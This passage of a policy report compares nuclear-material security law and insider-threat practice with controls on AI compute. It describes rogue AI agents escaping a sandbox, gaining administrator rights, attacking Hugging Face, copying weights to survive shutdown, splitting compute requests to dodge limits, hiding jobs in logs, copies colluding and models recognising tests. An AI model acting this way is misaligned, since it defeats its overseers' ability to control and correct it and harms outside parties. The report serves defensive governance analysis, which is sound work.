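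The Amendment could not take effect until two-thirds of the Convention's parties had joined it, which took more than a decade. Nicaragua's acceptance met that threshold in 2016, when the Convention had 152 parties, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security agreement to enter into force*. By 2025, the IAEA counted 165 parties to the Convention, of which 138 had joined the Amendment. The other 27 are still bound only by the 1980 text.

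The Amendment also lists twelve principles that states must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Among other things, a plant's licence holder should be mainly responsible for protecting it, the regulator should be independent of whoever promotes nuclear energy, and operators should rehearse their emergency plans. The Convention provides no inspectors to check compliance. A state has to tell the IAEA what laws it has passed, but responsibility for protection "rests entirely with that State". The IAEA publishes more detailed recommendations, which are now under revision, according to WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) on a meeting of the agency's guidance committee.

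The Amendment excludes military material from the treaty, along with any plant that contains it. Its preamble records only an understanding that states do and will protect such material stringently. The exception is large, because most of the world's highly enriched uranium is in military programmes. A compute treaty with the same wording could have an even larger one, because military agencies rent space in commercial data centres and a single military customer might exempt the whole building.

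### Three categories of material

The Convention sorts nuclear material by how useful it would be for making a bomb and requires more protection for more useful material. The thresholds below apply to material that has not become highly radioactive in a reactor.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
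| U-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| U-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | 1 kg to 10 kg |
| U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Category III material stored during international transport must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II material also needs constant surveillance and a barrier with few entrances. For Category I, the shipper must also admit only people "whose trustworthiness has been determined" and post guards who can quickly call in a response force.

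The Category I threshold is a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. The lower thresholds make sense because thieves might combine material from several thefts.

A similar table for accelerators would be hard to write. Two kilograms of plutonium are about equally dangerous in any plant, but the danger from a hundred accelerators depends on the model they run and what its tools and passwords allow it to do. A graded rule for compute would therefore have to be based on the model and its permissions as well as the number of chips.

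### Designing protection around time

The Amendment requires states to base protection on a current evaluation of the threat. Many do so by writing a design basis threat, the official description of the adversary that a plant's protection must be able to defeat. The US rules for civilian nuclear plants contain a public outline of one, which includes well-trained armed attackers in several teams, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The government keeps the number of attackers and their weapons secret. Without such a description, neither a plant's managers nor an inspector could judge whether the plant had enough guards.

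The designers then arrange sensors to detect intruders, barriers to delay them, and guards to stop them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from an association of AI developers, describes layered barriers as a way to give defenders more time to respond. The basic rule is that the delay remaining after detection must be longer than the guards' response time. Delay before detection helps very little, because the guards are not yet on their way.

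Suppose thieves need 15 minutes to steal plutonium from a small hypothetical store:

| Task | Minutes needed | Finished at minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence | 1 | 1 |
| Cross the yard | 1 | 2 |
| Break through the building door | 4 | 6 |
| Open the vault | 6 | 12 |
| Take the plutonium and leave | 3 | 15 |

The guards need nine minutes to respond to an alarm, one to check it and eight to arrive. If a sensor detects the thieves as they get through the fence, at minute 1, they have 14 minutes of work left. The guards arrive at minute 10, while the thieves are still working on the vault. If the only working sensor is inside the vault, the alarm comes at minute 12, when the thieves have three minutes of work left. The guards arrive at minute 21, six minutes after the thieves have gone.

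At this store, any alarm after minute 6 is too late. A thicker fence alone wouldn't change that, because it would only delay the thieves before they set off the first sensor. Even an early alarm can fail if people are slow to believe it. If the operator assumes a deer set off the fence alarm and spends seven minutes checking instead of one, the guards will arrive at minute 16, a minute too late.

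Sabotage leaves guards less time because saboteurs don't have to escape. If they only needed to reach the plutonium and blow it up, they could finish soon after minute 12, so guards who arrived at minute 10 would have about two minutes to spare instead of five.

### The intrusion at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium. The building had opened two years earlier at a cost of about $549 million. The activists painted slogans on the wall, threw blood at it and hammered on it before a guard confronted them.

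The Department of Energy's inspector general reported that the fence sensors had worked during the break-in, but cameras that guards could have used to check the alarms were out of order, some for months. The site had been sending people to look instead of repairing the equipment, and guards were used to frequent false alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance.

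Y-12 is a military site, so the Convention did not apply to it, but its protection followed the same design method. The activists were much weaker than any adversary in a plausible design basis threat. They got as far as they did because staff misinterpreted the alarms and failed to keep the cameras working, problems that a higher fence would not have fixed. The activists never tried to enter the building, so the intrusion did not test the defences inside or show that thieves could have taken uranium.

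After an alert on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning to an approved test and let the test continue, much as the guards at Y-12 attributed the hammering to maintenance. The attack on Hugging Face began 14 days later. Stopping a test takes far less time, so the alarm was early enough by the timing rule. Stopping that one run would probably not have been sufficient. OpenAI would also have had to suspend later runs until it had fixed the containment, and the sensors were not the reason it failed to do so.

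### Stolen chips and stolen weights

Thieves who want accelerators have to enter a building and carry heavy equipment out. Fences, cameras and guards work against them much as they do against uranium thieves, and the owner can apply the timing rule unchanged. The owner can also see afterwards that hardware is missing from the rack.

Weights need more adaptation because a thief can copy them over a network and leave the original in place. Nevo and colleagues' *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways of attacking them and proposed five security levels. Each level describes the attacker that the developer should probably be able to stop:

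- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
- Level 5: those organisations' highest-priority operations.

The five levels in the RAND study are in effect design basis threats for the theft of model weights. The study concluded that no company could reach the highest level quickly or without government help.

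Developers later adopted parts of this approach. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its safety framework to recommend security levels aligned with RAND's, with higher levels for models that have more dangerous capabilities. The Convention's categories are graded in a similar way, but by weight in kilograms instead of by capability. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced more than 100 security controls with its model Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access to weights. Its standard was meant to stop most groups without state backing, but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

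Anthropic's controls also included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If a hypothetical model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying takes about 28 hours. An alarm after three hours would then leave staff about 25 hours to cut the connection, and an incomplete copy is of little use. These figures assume that the thief has no second route out and can't compress the file much.

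This protection matters for rogue agents too, because an agent that copied its weights to another provider could survive a shutdown by its owner. But it does little to stop an agent that stays where it is and sends instructions. At 10 megabytes a second, an agent could send ten thousand one-kilobyte commands every second. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never needed to move their weights, so a strict limit on copying would probably have had almost no effect on the attack.

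### An agent that starts inside

The nuclear approach works partly because attackers lack nuclear material. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, describe access to material as the main bottleneck for a nonstate group that wants a crude bomb. They divide an attack on a plant into three stages: selecting a target, planning and gaining skills, and carrying out the attack. They conclude that an AI model would help most with the first two, because attackers will probably still need physical access to the most dangerous plants.

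An agent running on its owner's accelerators already has access, so it doesn't have to choose a data centre or get past the fence and guards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear security depends partly on restricting details of layouts and security systems, but an agent that helps maintain a company's software may need to read the equivalent documents.

In the timing example, this agent would start at the vault. It faces no delay in using compute it has been assigned, because the owner has already handed over the accelerators. If it misappropriates compute, the only delay comes from whatever separates it from the machines it is trying to use, which may be a single password. Nuclear plants face a similar problem with employees and have separate rules for them.

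A defender might reply that the owner can turn the perimeter inward to contain the agent, as OpenAI's sandbox attempted to do. The principle of using several independent layers applies equally well to containment, and so does the timing rule if the owner builds in a delay. For instance, the scheduling software could notify an engineer of any request for more than 32 accelerators and hold the request for 30 minutes. If the engineer needs 10 minutes to check and cancel it, there are 20 minutes to spare. Without the hold, an agent that takes 100 accelerators will have used about 17 accelerator-hours by the time the engineer stops it.

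The delay would also make honest users wait, and researchers who start large jobs all day might persuade the company to remove it. An agent could split its work into requests for 30 accelerators each, so the limit would have to apply to its total use. The delay must also run on a system that the agent can't control, because an agent with the kind of administrator rights that OpenAI's agents gained over a shared service could cancel the delay before submitting the job.

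The owner would also need a different design basis threat. A reasonable one would be many copies of the owner's most capable model, working together for days with every password that staff have given them or left where they can find it. RAND's levels describe people trying to get in and take the weights, so a company could meet a high level and still have weak controls on what the model itself may do. The owner would have to revise the threat description with every new model, whereas a nuclear regulator can often leave its own unchanged for years.

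### Using material without authority

Two provisions of the Convention could be better suited than fences to an agent already inside the perimeter, because neither requires anyone to remove the material. The first makes it an offence to deal with nuclear material "without lawful authority". It covers "receipt, possession, use, transfer, alteration, disposal or dispersal", so it could apply to someone who misused plutonium without taking it out of the plant. But the act must cause, or be likely to cause, death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment, so the provision does not ban all unauthorised use.

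The offences of theft, embezzlement and fraudulent obtaining have no such condition. Between them, the Convention's offences roughly match the four kinds of access:

| Kind of access | Closest offence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Use without lawful authority | The owner did authorise the machines, and serious harm must be likely |
| Misappropriated | Embezzlement | The machines never leave the owner |
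| Rented | Fraudulent obtaining | An agent that deceives nobody and pays its bill has committed no fraud |
| Hijacked | Theft | The victim keeps the machines and loses only their use |

How well this model fits compute assigned to an AI agent depends on how "authority" is defined. Someone holding plutonium has lawful authority if the state has licensed them to hold it. An agent's authority to run a particular job usually depends on its owner's instructions, which may be vague. A compute offence based on this model would need a precise record of what the owner had allowed. Without one, a court would have trouble deciding whether the use was unauthorised or just unexpected.

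The larger problem is that the offences apply to people. The treaty requires states to establish jurisdiction over offenders who are their nationals or are in their territory, to detain suspects and to treat them fairly. A model has no nationality, and copies of it may be running in several countries at once. The threat of prison doesn't restrain it either, except perhaps through what it has learned about how people behave.

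The criminal provisions could apply to a person who used an agent as a tool, although the Amendment's offence of directing "others" was presumably written for human accomplices. The treaty requires "intentional commission", so a company whose agent escaped through poor containment would not have committed any of these crimes. The Convention deals with careless operators through licences, state inspections and penalties for breaking licence conditions. These measures seem more useful against rogue agents than the criminal provisions, since the owner can respond to a penalty and switch off the machines.

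Many countries already punish unauthorised access to computers, so a new offence might add little to their domestic law. The Convention's rules on cooperation might help more. They require states to name a point of contact, warn other affected states of a theft as soon as possible, and share evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a point of contact would have given Hugging Face somebody to call as soon as it found an OpenAI address in its investigation, though it wouldn't have helped OpenAI detect the break-in on its own.

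### Sabotage with the material in place

The second provision is the duty to protect against sabotage, which the Amendment defines as "any deliberate act directed against a nuclear facility or nuclear material" that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. A saboteur doesn't need to take anything, so the inventory might still be complete after a successful attack. Similarly, a data centre still has all its chips after a rogue AI has run a job on them.

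To protect a nuclear plant against sabotage, engineers identify the equipment that would lead to a large release of radiation if someone disabled it. They then give those pumps, power supplies and control rooms extra protection, even though a thief would have no interest in them. The owner of a data centre could make a similar list of the systems an AI agent would need to do serious damage. It would probably include the job scheduler, the password store, the connections to outside networks and the machines that hold model weights. The accelerators might come fairly low on the list.

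Sabotage is a better model for misappropriated compute than theft is, but the comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, a rogue agent needs the data centre to keep working, whereas a saboteur attacks the plant. Operators may notice when a pump stops, but an accelerator running an unauthorised job looks much like one running an approved job. Second, the harm from misappropriated compute tends to occur somewhere else, as it did at Hugging Face, so an owner protecting only its own building and staff might underestimate it. A compute rule would have to define the harm to include damage to outsiders.

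The need to prove intent causes problems here as well. In 2013 a US jury convicted the Y-12 activists of sabotage under a national law, but an appeals court overturned those convictions two years later because prosecutors had not proved that the activists intended to interfere with national defence, even though they had explained their motives at length. An AI agent's intent would be harder still to prove, since investigators with access to its chains of thought may disagree about why it acted. Giving owners a duty to prevent sabotage avoids this problem, because they must protect the equipment whatever the attacker's reasons.

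The Amendment also requires states to limit the consequences of successful sabotage, and calls for operators to practice their emergency plans. For an AI developer, a drill could mean timing staff as they find and stop every running copy of one model. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down the last known checkpoint of its research model nine days after connecting the attack to its own agents. A drill would probably have revealed beforehand that some copies were hard to find.

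## The Luch uranium theft and protection against insiders

A nuclear plant's fence and guards do little to stop its own employees from stealing nuclear material. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and nobody at the institute noticed. Potter and Sokova (2002) call it the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that was significant for weapons proliferation.

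Most known thieves of nuclear material have been insiders, people who could use their authorised access for theft or sabotage. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took powder or other loose material without anyone noticing it was missing, which also suggests an insider was responsible.

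### How Smirnov took the uranium

According to *Insider Threats* (Hobbs and Moran, 2015), Smirnov weighed highly enriched uranium, recorded it and issued it to research teams. The institute accepted a loss of about 3 per cent because some material always spills or ends up in the waste. In a 1996 interview with the American television series Frontline, published under the wrong first name as *Yuri Smirnov*, he explained that a careful worker lost less than this. He could therefore take about 1 per cent a month and stay within the limit.

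From May 1992, he would wait until his colleagues went out to smoke, fill a glass vial of the kind staff used for samples with uranium, clean the vial and hide it in his bag. The exits had no radiation detectors and nobody searched him. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony, and the next day he threw the vial away with the laboratory's waste. Hobbs and Moran estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times in three and a half months. He had got the idea from a newspaper story about another theft, and he stopped when he thought he had reached the 1,200 grams mentioned in it. Investigators later found that he had 1,538 grams.

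These figures are consistent. Twenty-five to 30 removals would average 51 to 62 grams each, and Smirnov said a vial held about 60. If he meant 1 per cent of the material he processed each month, the laboratory was handling about 44 kg a month and would have accepted losses of 4.6 kg over the whole period, three times what he stole. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, describes the 1.5 kg as 1 per cent of the facility's material, which agrees if she means the amount processed in those months. But Smirnov told PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* that someone could take 3 per cent without arousing suspicion, so the percentages are rough.

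Police intercepted the uranium at Podolsk railway station on 9 October 1992, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*. Smirnov says he was on his way to Moscow to leave it in a luggage locker while he looked for a buyer. He hoped for at most 500 dollars, about two years' pay, and wanted a new refrigerator and stove. On the platform he greeted some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from their factory, and the officers arrested him along with them. He told the police what was in his lead-wrapped containers because he was afraid they would open them. A court gave him three years' probation.

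*Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different version, in which the thefts lasted five months and the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. The police were not looking for uranium in either version.

### Five rules and what they would have done at Luch

The IAEA's 2020 guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* attributes an insider's advantage to access, authority and knowledge. Smirnov had all three, since he worked in the laboratory, kept its records and knew how much loss his managers would tolerate. The guide also distinguishes abrupt theft from protracted theft, in which an insider repeatedly takes amounts too small to show up in the accounts. Each of Smirnov's vials would have been in the lowest of the Convention's three categories of material, but the full jar was in Category II.

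Five rules in nuclear practice are especially relevant to this kind of theft.

- Vetting: the employer checks a person's identity, work history and trustworthiness before giving them access, and repeats the trustworthiness check during employment. Assessors look for debts, grievances, addictions and anything else that might motivate a crime.
- Least access: people may enter only the areas, read only the documents and use only the computer functions that their work requires, and only during their shifts.
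- Separation of duties: managers divide tasks so that nobody has enough access, authority and knowledge to complete a theft alone.
- The two-person rule: nobody works alone with the material, so a thief needs an accomplice or a very inattentive colleague.
- Frequent local inventories: the plant keeps separate accounts for small areas and checks them often, so a loss shows up soon and near the place where it happened.

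Separation of duties would probably have made Smirnov's theft much harder, because a second employee would have weighed the uranium or kept the books. Camp thinks a two-person rule, a better security culture and stronger physical measures would have helped detect the theft or even prevented it. Detectors at the exits might also have worked. Hobbs and Moran report that in 2009 a contamination monitor at Los Alamos in the United States caught a technician leaving his work area with a piece of gold solder contaminated with plutonium.

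Vetting would have been less useful. Smirnov had been a trusted employee for many years, and his motive appeared only when inflation destroyed the value of his salary in 1992. Bunn and Sagan use him as an example of why managers shouldn't rely on background checks. They also mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow. Edwards, Scott and Rodger also warn nuclear operators in *Insider Threat* (2018) against relying too heavily on rules such as vetting.

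More frequent inventories might not have caught him either, because he worked neatly enough that his recorded loss could stay within 3 per cent however often somebody checked it. The institute also needed a lower limit. Camp suggests that security staff set limits well below the IAEA's, which relate to the amount of material needed for a weapon, because even a few grams might be dangerous in terrorists' hands.

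### An account of accelerator-hours

The owner of a data centre could keep a similar account of computing time. Suppose it has 10,000 accelerators, which can supply 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. Just as a plant compares its recorded and measured stock to find material unaccounted for, the owner subtracts the hours it can explain from the hours available:

| Use on one day | Accelerator-hours |
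|---|---|
| Approved jobs | 204,000 |
| Idle | 28,800 |
| Under repair | 6,000 |
| Unexplained | 1,200 |
| Total available | 240,000 |

In this invented example, the records reconcile to within 0.5 per cent. If the owner accepts that margin, an agent could take 1,200 accelerator-hours a day, as much as 50 accelerators running around the clock, without exceeding it. A real owner might achieve a smaller margin, since software can count hours more precisely than a technician can weigh powder. But jobs crash and engineers sometimes run tests without booking them, which makes the records harder to reconcile.

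The idle hours could hide much more. If the owner assumes that an accelerator is idle whenever nobody has booked it, the unexplained figure will always be small, even when an agent is using many unbooked machines. The owner has to measure whether each machine is working, for instance by checking how much power it draws.

Separate accounts for parts of the data centre would reveal some kinds of misuse. With 100 groups of 100 accelerators, each group supplies 2,400 accelerator-hours a day, so a limit of 0.5 per cent is 12 hours per group. An agent that took all its 1,200 hours from one group would use half of that group's capacity, which would be obvious. But if it took 12 hours from every group, none of the accounts would exceed the limit.

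Adding up the discrepancies over a longer period is a better way to find a small, steady loss. Suppose the owner's daily bookkeeping errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 600 hours. Over 30 days they would partly cancel out, and their total would have a standard deviation of about 3,300 hours. An agent taking 1,200 hours a day would have taken 36,000 by then, about 11 times that standard deviation.

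However, this works only if the errors are random. If the booking software always misses 0.5 per cent of the hours, the owner may accept that as normal, as Luch accepted its 3 per cent. An agent that could fix the software's mistake might then use that many hours itself without changing the total.

### Misuse of approved hours

An hour-by-hour account is most useful for detecting misappropriated compute. If the agent misuses compute assigned to it, the account has no gap, because every hour is recorded under an approved job. Better measurement would not help, since the accelerators were busy and the job had permission to use them.

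Smirnov worked carefully enough to lose less uranium than the accepted loss, and he kept the difference. An AI agent could do something similar with compute. Suppose it has 64 accelerators for 48 hours, or 3,072 accelerator-hours, to improve a translation model. If it can finish in 2,000, it can use the other 1,072 for something else and still deliver the model on time. The owner might notice if the task were routine and earlier runs had taken 2,000 accelerator-hours, but in research, often nobody knows how long a job should take.

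Nuclear guidance covers misuse without removal. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2019) describes control as ensuring that nobody misuses material or moves it from its assigned place without approval. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) recommends an alarm if someone may have removed material or "used [it] in an unauthorized manner". Preventing and detecting misuse is the right aim for assigned compute too, but accounting for hours of use can't achieve it.

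Smirnov could add each vial of uranium to his jar, but unused accelerator-hours can't be saved up, which partly favours the owner of the compute. An agent that takes 50 accelerators for 30 days gets as many hours as it would from 1,500 accelerators in one day, but it never has 1,500 at once. An agent that kept its share small would therefore be unable to run any job that needs a very large number of chips working together.

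That constrains the agent less on jobs it can do gradually. It can save its progress, continue the next day, and keep what it has produced, such as a list of passwords or the weights of a newly trained model. A low limit on unexplained hours slows such an agent down, but the owner would still have to find it eventually.

### Agents as insiders

An AI agent working inside a company has much the same advantages as a human insider, though the IAEA's definition of an insider refers to "an individual" and so doesn't literally include a program. The agent has access to machines, often the authority to start jobs on them, and possibly more knowledge of the company's software than any one employee.

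An AI agent's motive may differ from a thief's. The IAEA's guide is mostly about insiders who act maliciously, although it recognises that an outsider can exploit an employee who doesn't realise it. Bunn and Sagan criticised the 2008 edition for concentrating on malice, since people with bad judgement have also caused serious incidents. They mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into a control computer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant to draw attention to the plant's poor security and earn a reward. This broader view would include an agent that breaks rules to finish its task, and the owner could protect against it without deciding whether it meant harm.

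#### Vetting a model

There is no settled way to vet AI agents. A model has no debts or previous employers to check, but developers can test how it behaves. In one way this is better than vetting a person, because developers can put the same model through thousands of tempting situations before giving it any access.

It is hard to know how far the results apply outside the test. In 2004, US inspectors reported that guard managers at the Y-12 weapons site had told the guards, up to three weeks ahead, which buildings a mock attack would target. Bunn and Sagan recount that the guards had earned "outstanding" scores, but the scores were little evidence of how they would handle a surprise. Test results for a model that can recognise a test may be misleading for much the same reason.

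A model's behaviour also depends on its situation, as Smirnov's did. Smirnov faced inflation, and many of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had impossible tasks. The IAEA recommends more frequent checks on people who administer networks or work with nuclear material. The equivalent for an agent would be a new test whenever the owner changes the model, its tools or the kind of task it performs. A company that makes such changes several times a week will be tempted to skip some tests.

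#### Narrow permissions

Least access and separation of duties carry over to AI agents much better. The owner can give an agent credentials that permit only what its job requires, and have a separate system keep the records. At Luch, the man who used the uranium also recorded how much was left, which let him hide the theft. An agent that both starts jobs and keeps the job log could hide unauthorized jobs in the same way.

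The best argument for treating agents as insiders is that software can refuse an agent every file and machine that isn't on its list, and record each attempt. An employer can't stop an engineer from remembering a document or glancing into the next room. Human checks are also often cruder. Hobbs and Moran recount that in 1979 a temporary worker took two cans of low enriched uranium from a General Electric fuel plant in the United States. He got in at night by showing a driving licence of the same colour as a permanent employee's badge, which a computer checking digital credentials wouldn't have accepted.

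An organization can set narrow permissions and then not use them. Bunn visited a Russian institute where staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because work in the building next door kept setting it off, so every employee knew which day would be best for a theft. An engineer whose AI agent keeps stopping to ask for permission has a similar reason to give it a password that gives it access to everything.

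Permissions can also restrict what an agent does with its assigned compute, though they don't limit the number of hours. If the translation agent has no connection to outside networks, it can't use its spare 1,072 hours to probe other companies. It could still prepare an attack for later or train a model that nobody asked for. How much the owner can restrict depends on the task, since some agents need the internet for their approved work.

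#### Two copies are not two people

The two-person rule works because a thief usually can't count on a colleague's help. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal if given the chance, and each employee's willingness is independent of the others'. Both members of a random pair would then be willing in only one case in 10,000.

This assumption is optimistic even for people. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which about 10 per cent involved several insiders, and describe a group at a Russian nuclear weapons plant who tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998. Outsiders can also coerce both people at once. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault, so in 2004 thieves seized the families of two managers and stole £26 million.

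Copies of an AI model have more in common than two employees do, because they run on the same weights. If one copy has a 1 in 100 chance of wanting to misuse compute and, for illustration, a second would agree in 90 per cent of those cases, the chance that both would be willing is 0.9 in 100, almost as high as for one copy alone. Hundreds of copies joined the attack on Hugging Face, which makes it a poor assumption that copies decide independently. The attack doesn't show that any two copies would collude, because those copies had exchanged messages and OpenAI had trained most of them to cooperate.

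Different instructions might make a second copy of the same model more sceptical, and a model from another developer might share fewer of the first model's faults. For important decisions, a person seems safer as the second approver, provided they have time to understand the request.

Agents act so quickly that having people check every action is impractical. If one agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each, the owner would need about seven people, who would probably soon start approving actions without reading them. The owner therefore has to reserve human approval for a few steps, such as adding accelerators, creating new credentials or copying weights. Nuclear practice has a similar rule that staff authorise movements of material beforehand, and the IAEA suggests a daily or weekly schedule so that others can notice anything that isn't on it. A schedule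 of approved jobs would work in the same way, but an agent could still misuse the time within an approved job before anyone reviewed it.

### Rented and hijacked machines

Insider rules have less effect once an agent leaves its owner's machines. If it rents compute with the owner's money, separation of duties can still help, because many companies already require one person to order a service and another to approve the payment. If the agent pays with money from elsewhere, its owner may not see the purchase. The cloud provider has no reason to treat the agent as an insider, since the agent is a customer.

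An agent that hijacks machines is an outsider, but it may be using an employee's stolen password. If the victim's company gives employees only the access their jobs require, that limits what the agent can reach with the password. A record of computing hours could also reveal programs that nobody had booked. Such a record is less likely to expose the agent at a cloud provider. If the agent breaks into a customer's account and starts jobs there, the provider will charge every hour to that customer and its records will balance. The customer may discover the misuse only when the bill arrives.

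## Security Council Resolution 1540

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material binds only the states that have joined it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 placed similar duties on every UN member, and it covers nuclear, chemical, and biological weapons. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, less than three months after A.Q. Khan confessed on television to running his sales network, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

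### What states have to do

The first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) contain the main duties.

- Paragraph 1: states must not give any form of support to nonstate actors that try to make, obtain, move or use these weapons or the missiles and other systems that deliver them.
- Paragraph 2: states must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit nonstate actors from doing any of this. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and people who help or pay for the work.
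- Paragraph 3(a): states must account for and secure the weapons and "related materials" in production, use, storage and transport.
- Paragraph 3(b): states must protect them physically.
- Paragraph 3(c): border officials and police must act against trafficking and brokering, which means arranging deals between other parties.
- Paragraph 3(d): states must control exports and goods passing through their ports, along with the financing and transport of such trade. They must check who will finally use the goods and penalise violations.

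The resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and that are covered by relevant treaties, supplier arrangements or national control lists. Paragraph 2 bans weapons, which no private person has a good reason to own, while paragraph 3 regulates goods that also have lawful uses.

In the remaining, weaker paragraphs, the Council only "calls upon" states to report on their progress, draw up control lists where necessary, and find ways to inform industry. That phrase usually signals a request, whereas "decides" creates a duty. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the reports as an obligation, which goes further than the resolution's wording.

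Resolution 1540 also gives no quantities. It requires "appropriate effective" measures and leaves each government to work out what those are, whereas the Convention sets protection levels for plutonium by its weight in grams.

### Legislation by fifteen states

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Council to impose binding measures once it has found a threat to international peace. The Council has typically used this power in a particular crisis, for example to impose sanctions on Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. In Resolution 1540, it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to be a threat and required every state to pass permanent laws. Even a state that had never signed the Convention on the Physical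 Protection of Nuclear Material therefore had to guard nuclear material.

Many governments disliked that the resolution bound all UN members, most of which had no vote on it, whereas a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. According to Stimson, India objected to the Council's assuming "new and wider powers of legislation on behalf of the international community". The drafting process added to the discontent. Reaching Critical Will reports that the United States circulated a draft among the five permanent members in December 2003, and they discussed it for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members. Forty-eight states are listed as speaking in an open debate on 22 April, six days before the vote. The drafters responded to the criticism by adding references to cooperation through international and regional organisations.

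In *Security Council Resolution 1540*, Datan (2005) describes how a plan mainly about countering proliferation became a narrower code of conduct that the permanent members could accept. Objections continued after the vote, and in a 2007 debate Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role, while Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions". Both countries, along with Iran and South Africa, feared that governments were forgetting about disarmament.

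The best defence of the Council's method is that it was fast and covered every state. The existing treaties had different members and rules. The Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led scheme launched in 2003 to intercept suspicious shipments, was voluntary and open only by invitation. Resolution 1540 went from first draft to binding text in about four months, whereas the Convention's 2005 Amendment took more than ten years to enter into force.

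AI changes so quickly that a gap of that size might justify some loss of consent. But the Council can speed up only the creation of the duty. Each parliament still has to write the law, and a government that resented the resolution may delay it.

### The committee and its record

The resolution set up a committee of all 15 Council members for an initial two years. In 2011, Resolution 1977 gave the committee a formal group of experts, initially eight. The Council has repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate, most recently in November 2022, when Resolution 2663 extended it until November 2032 and provided for comprehensive reviews after five years and before the mandate ends.

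Experts turned the resolution's requirements into a matrix, a table in which the committee can record each state's laws and measures. It helps governments see which requirements they have missed. But a completed cell is weak evidence of security, because it may show only that a law exists. A country could have a law on accounting for uranium and still have a laboratory like Luch that accepts a 3 per cent loss every month.

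The figures suggest uneven effort. Stimson counts 47 states that have submitted voluntary plans to carry out the resolution, about a quarter of the UN's 193 members. In 2020, 123 states had named an official as their contact with the committee. A survey reached 105 of these officials, and 34 replied, many of whom had difficulty with reporting or were unclear about their role. These numbers measure paperwork, and a state with good laws might have no plan. But an official who doesn't understand the job is unlikely to be much help in an emergency.

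The experts' limited authority is part of the problem. They can't approach a government unless it asks, and they can't advise it directly on how best to carry out the resolution. All the duties officially have equal weight, so states tend to start with whatever they already care about or can get help with. In 2011, the Council asked the committee to consider a technical reference guide, but the committee never produced one. Governments can review one another's progress, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did in 2017, but only if they volunteer.

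The resolution also contains no penalty for a state that ignores it. States must punish traders who break export rules, but if a government never writes those rules, the Council would need a new decision to punish it, which any permanent member could veto.

Many states lack staff. In the 2007 debate, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued that reporting was hard for small countries. Nineteen years later, the Gambia's defence ministry and the UN disarmament office held a two-day workshop to make officials more aware of the resolution (The Point, *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations*, 2026).

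Still, the resolution has helped to produce laws. A letter in *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the UN crime research institute UNICRI's journal devoted to the resolution, reports that Qatar passed a law on trade in sensitive goods in 2024, that Moldova had recently passed one too, and that Vietnam was drafting a law on weapons of mass destruction. The letter comes from people who work on the EU and US programmes that help countries draft such laws, and the US State Department pays for the journal, so they have reasons to give the resolution credit. Moldova's law was also meant to satisfy EU requirements. But the resolution gave foreign advisers a standard to work from and officials an argument for spending time on a threat that may have seemed remote.

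On this evidence, Resolution 1540 works fairly well for governments that are willing to act but lack expertise, and poorly for those that are unwilling. Nobody can say with confidence how many thefts or sales it has prevented.

### Could an AI agent be a nonstate actor?

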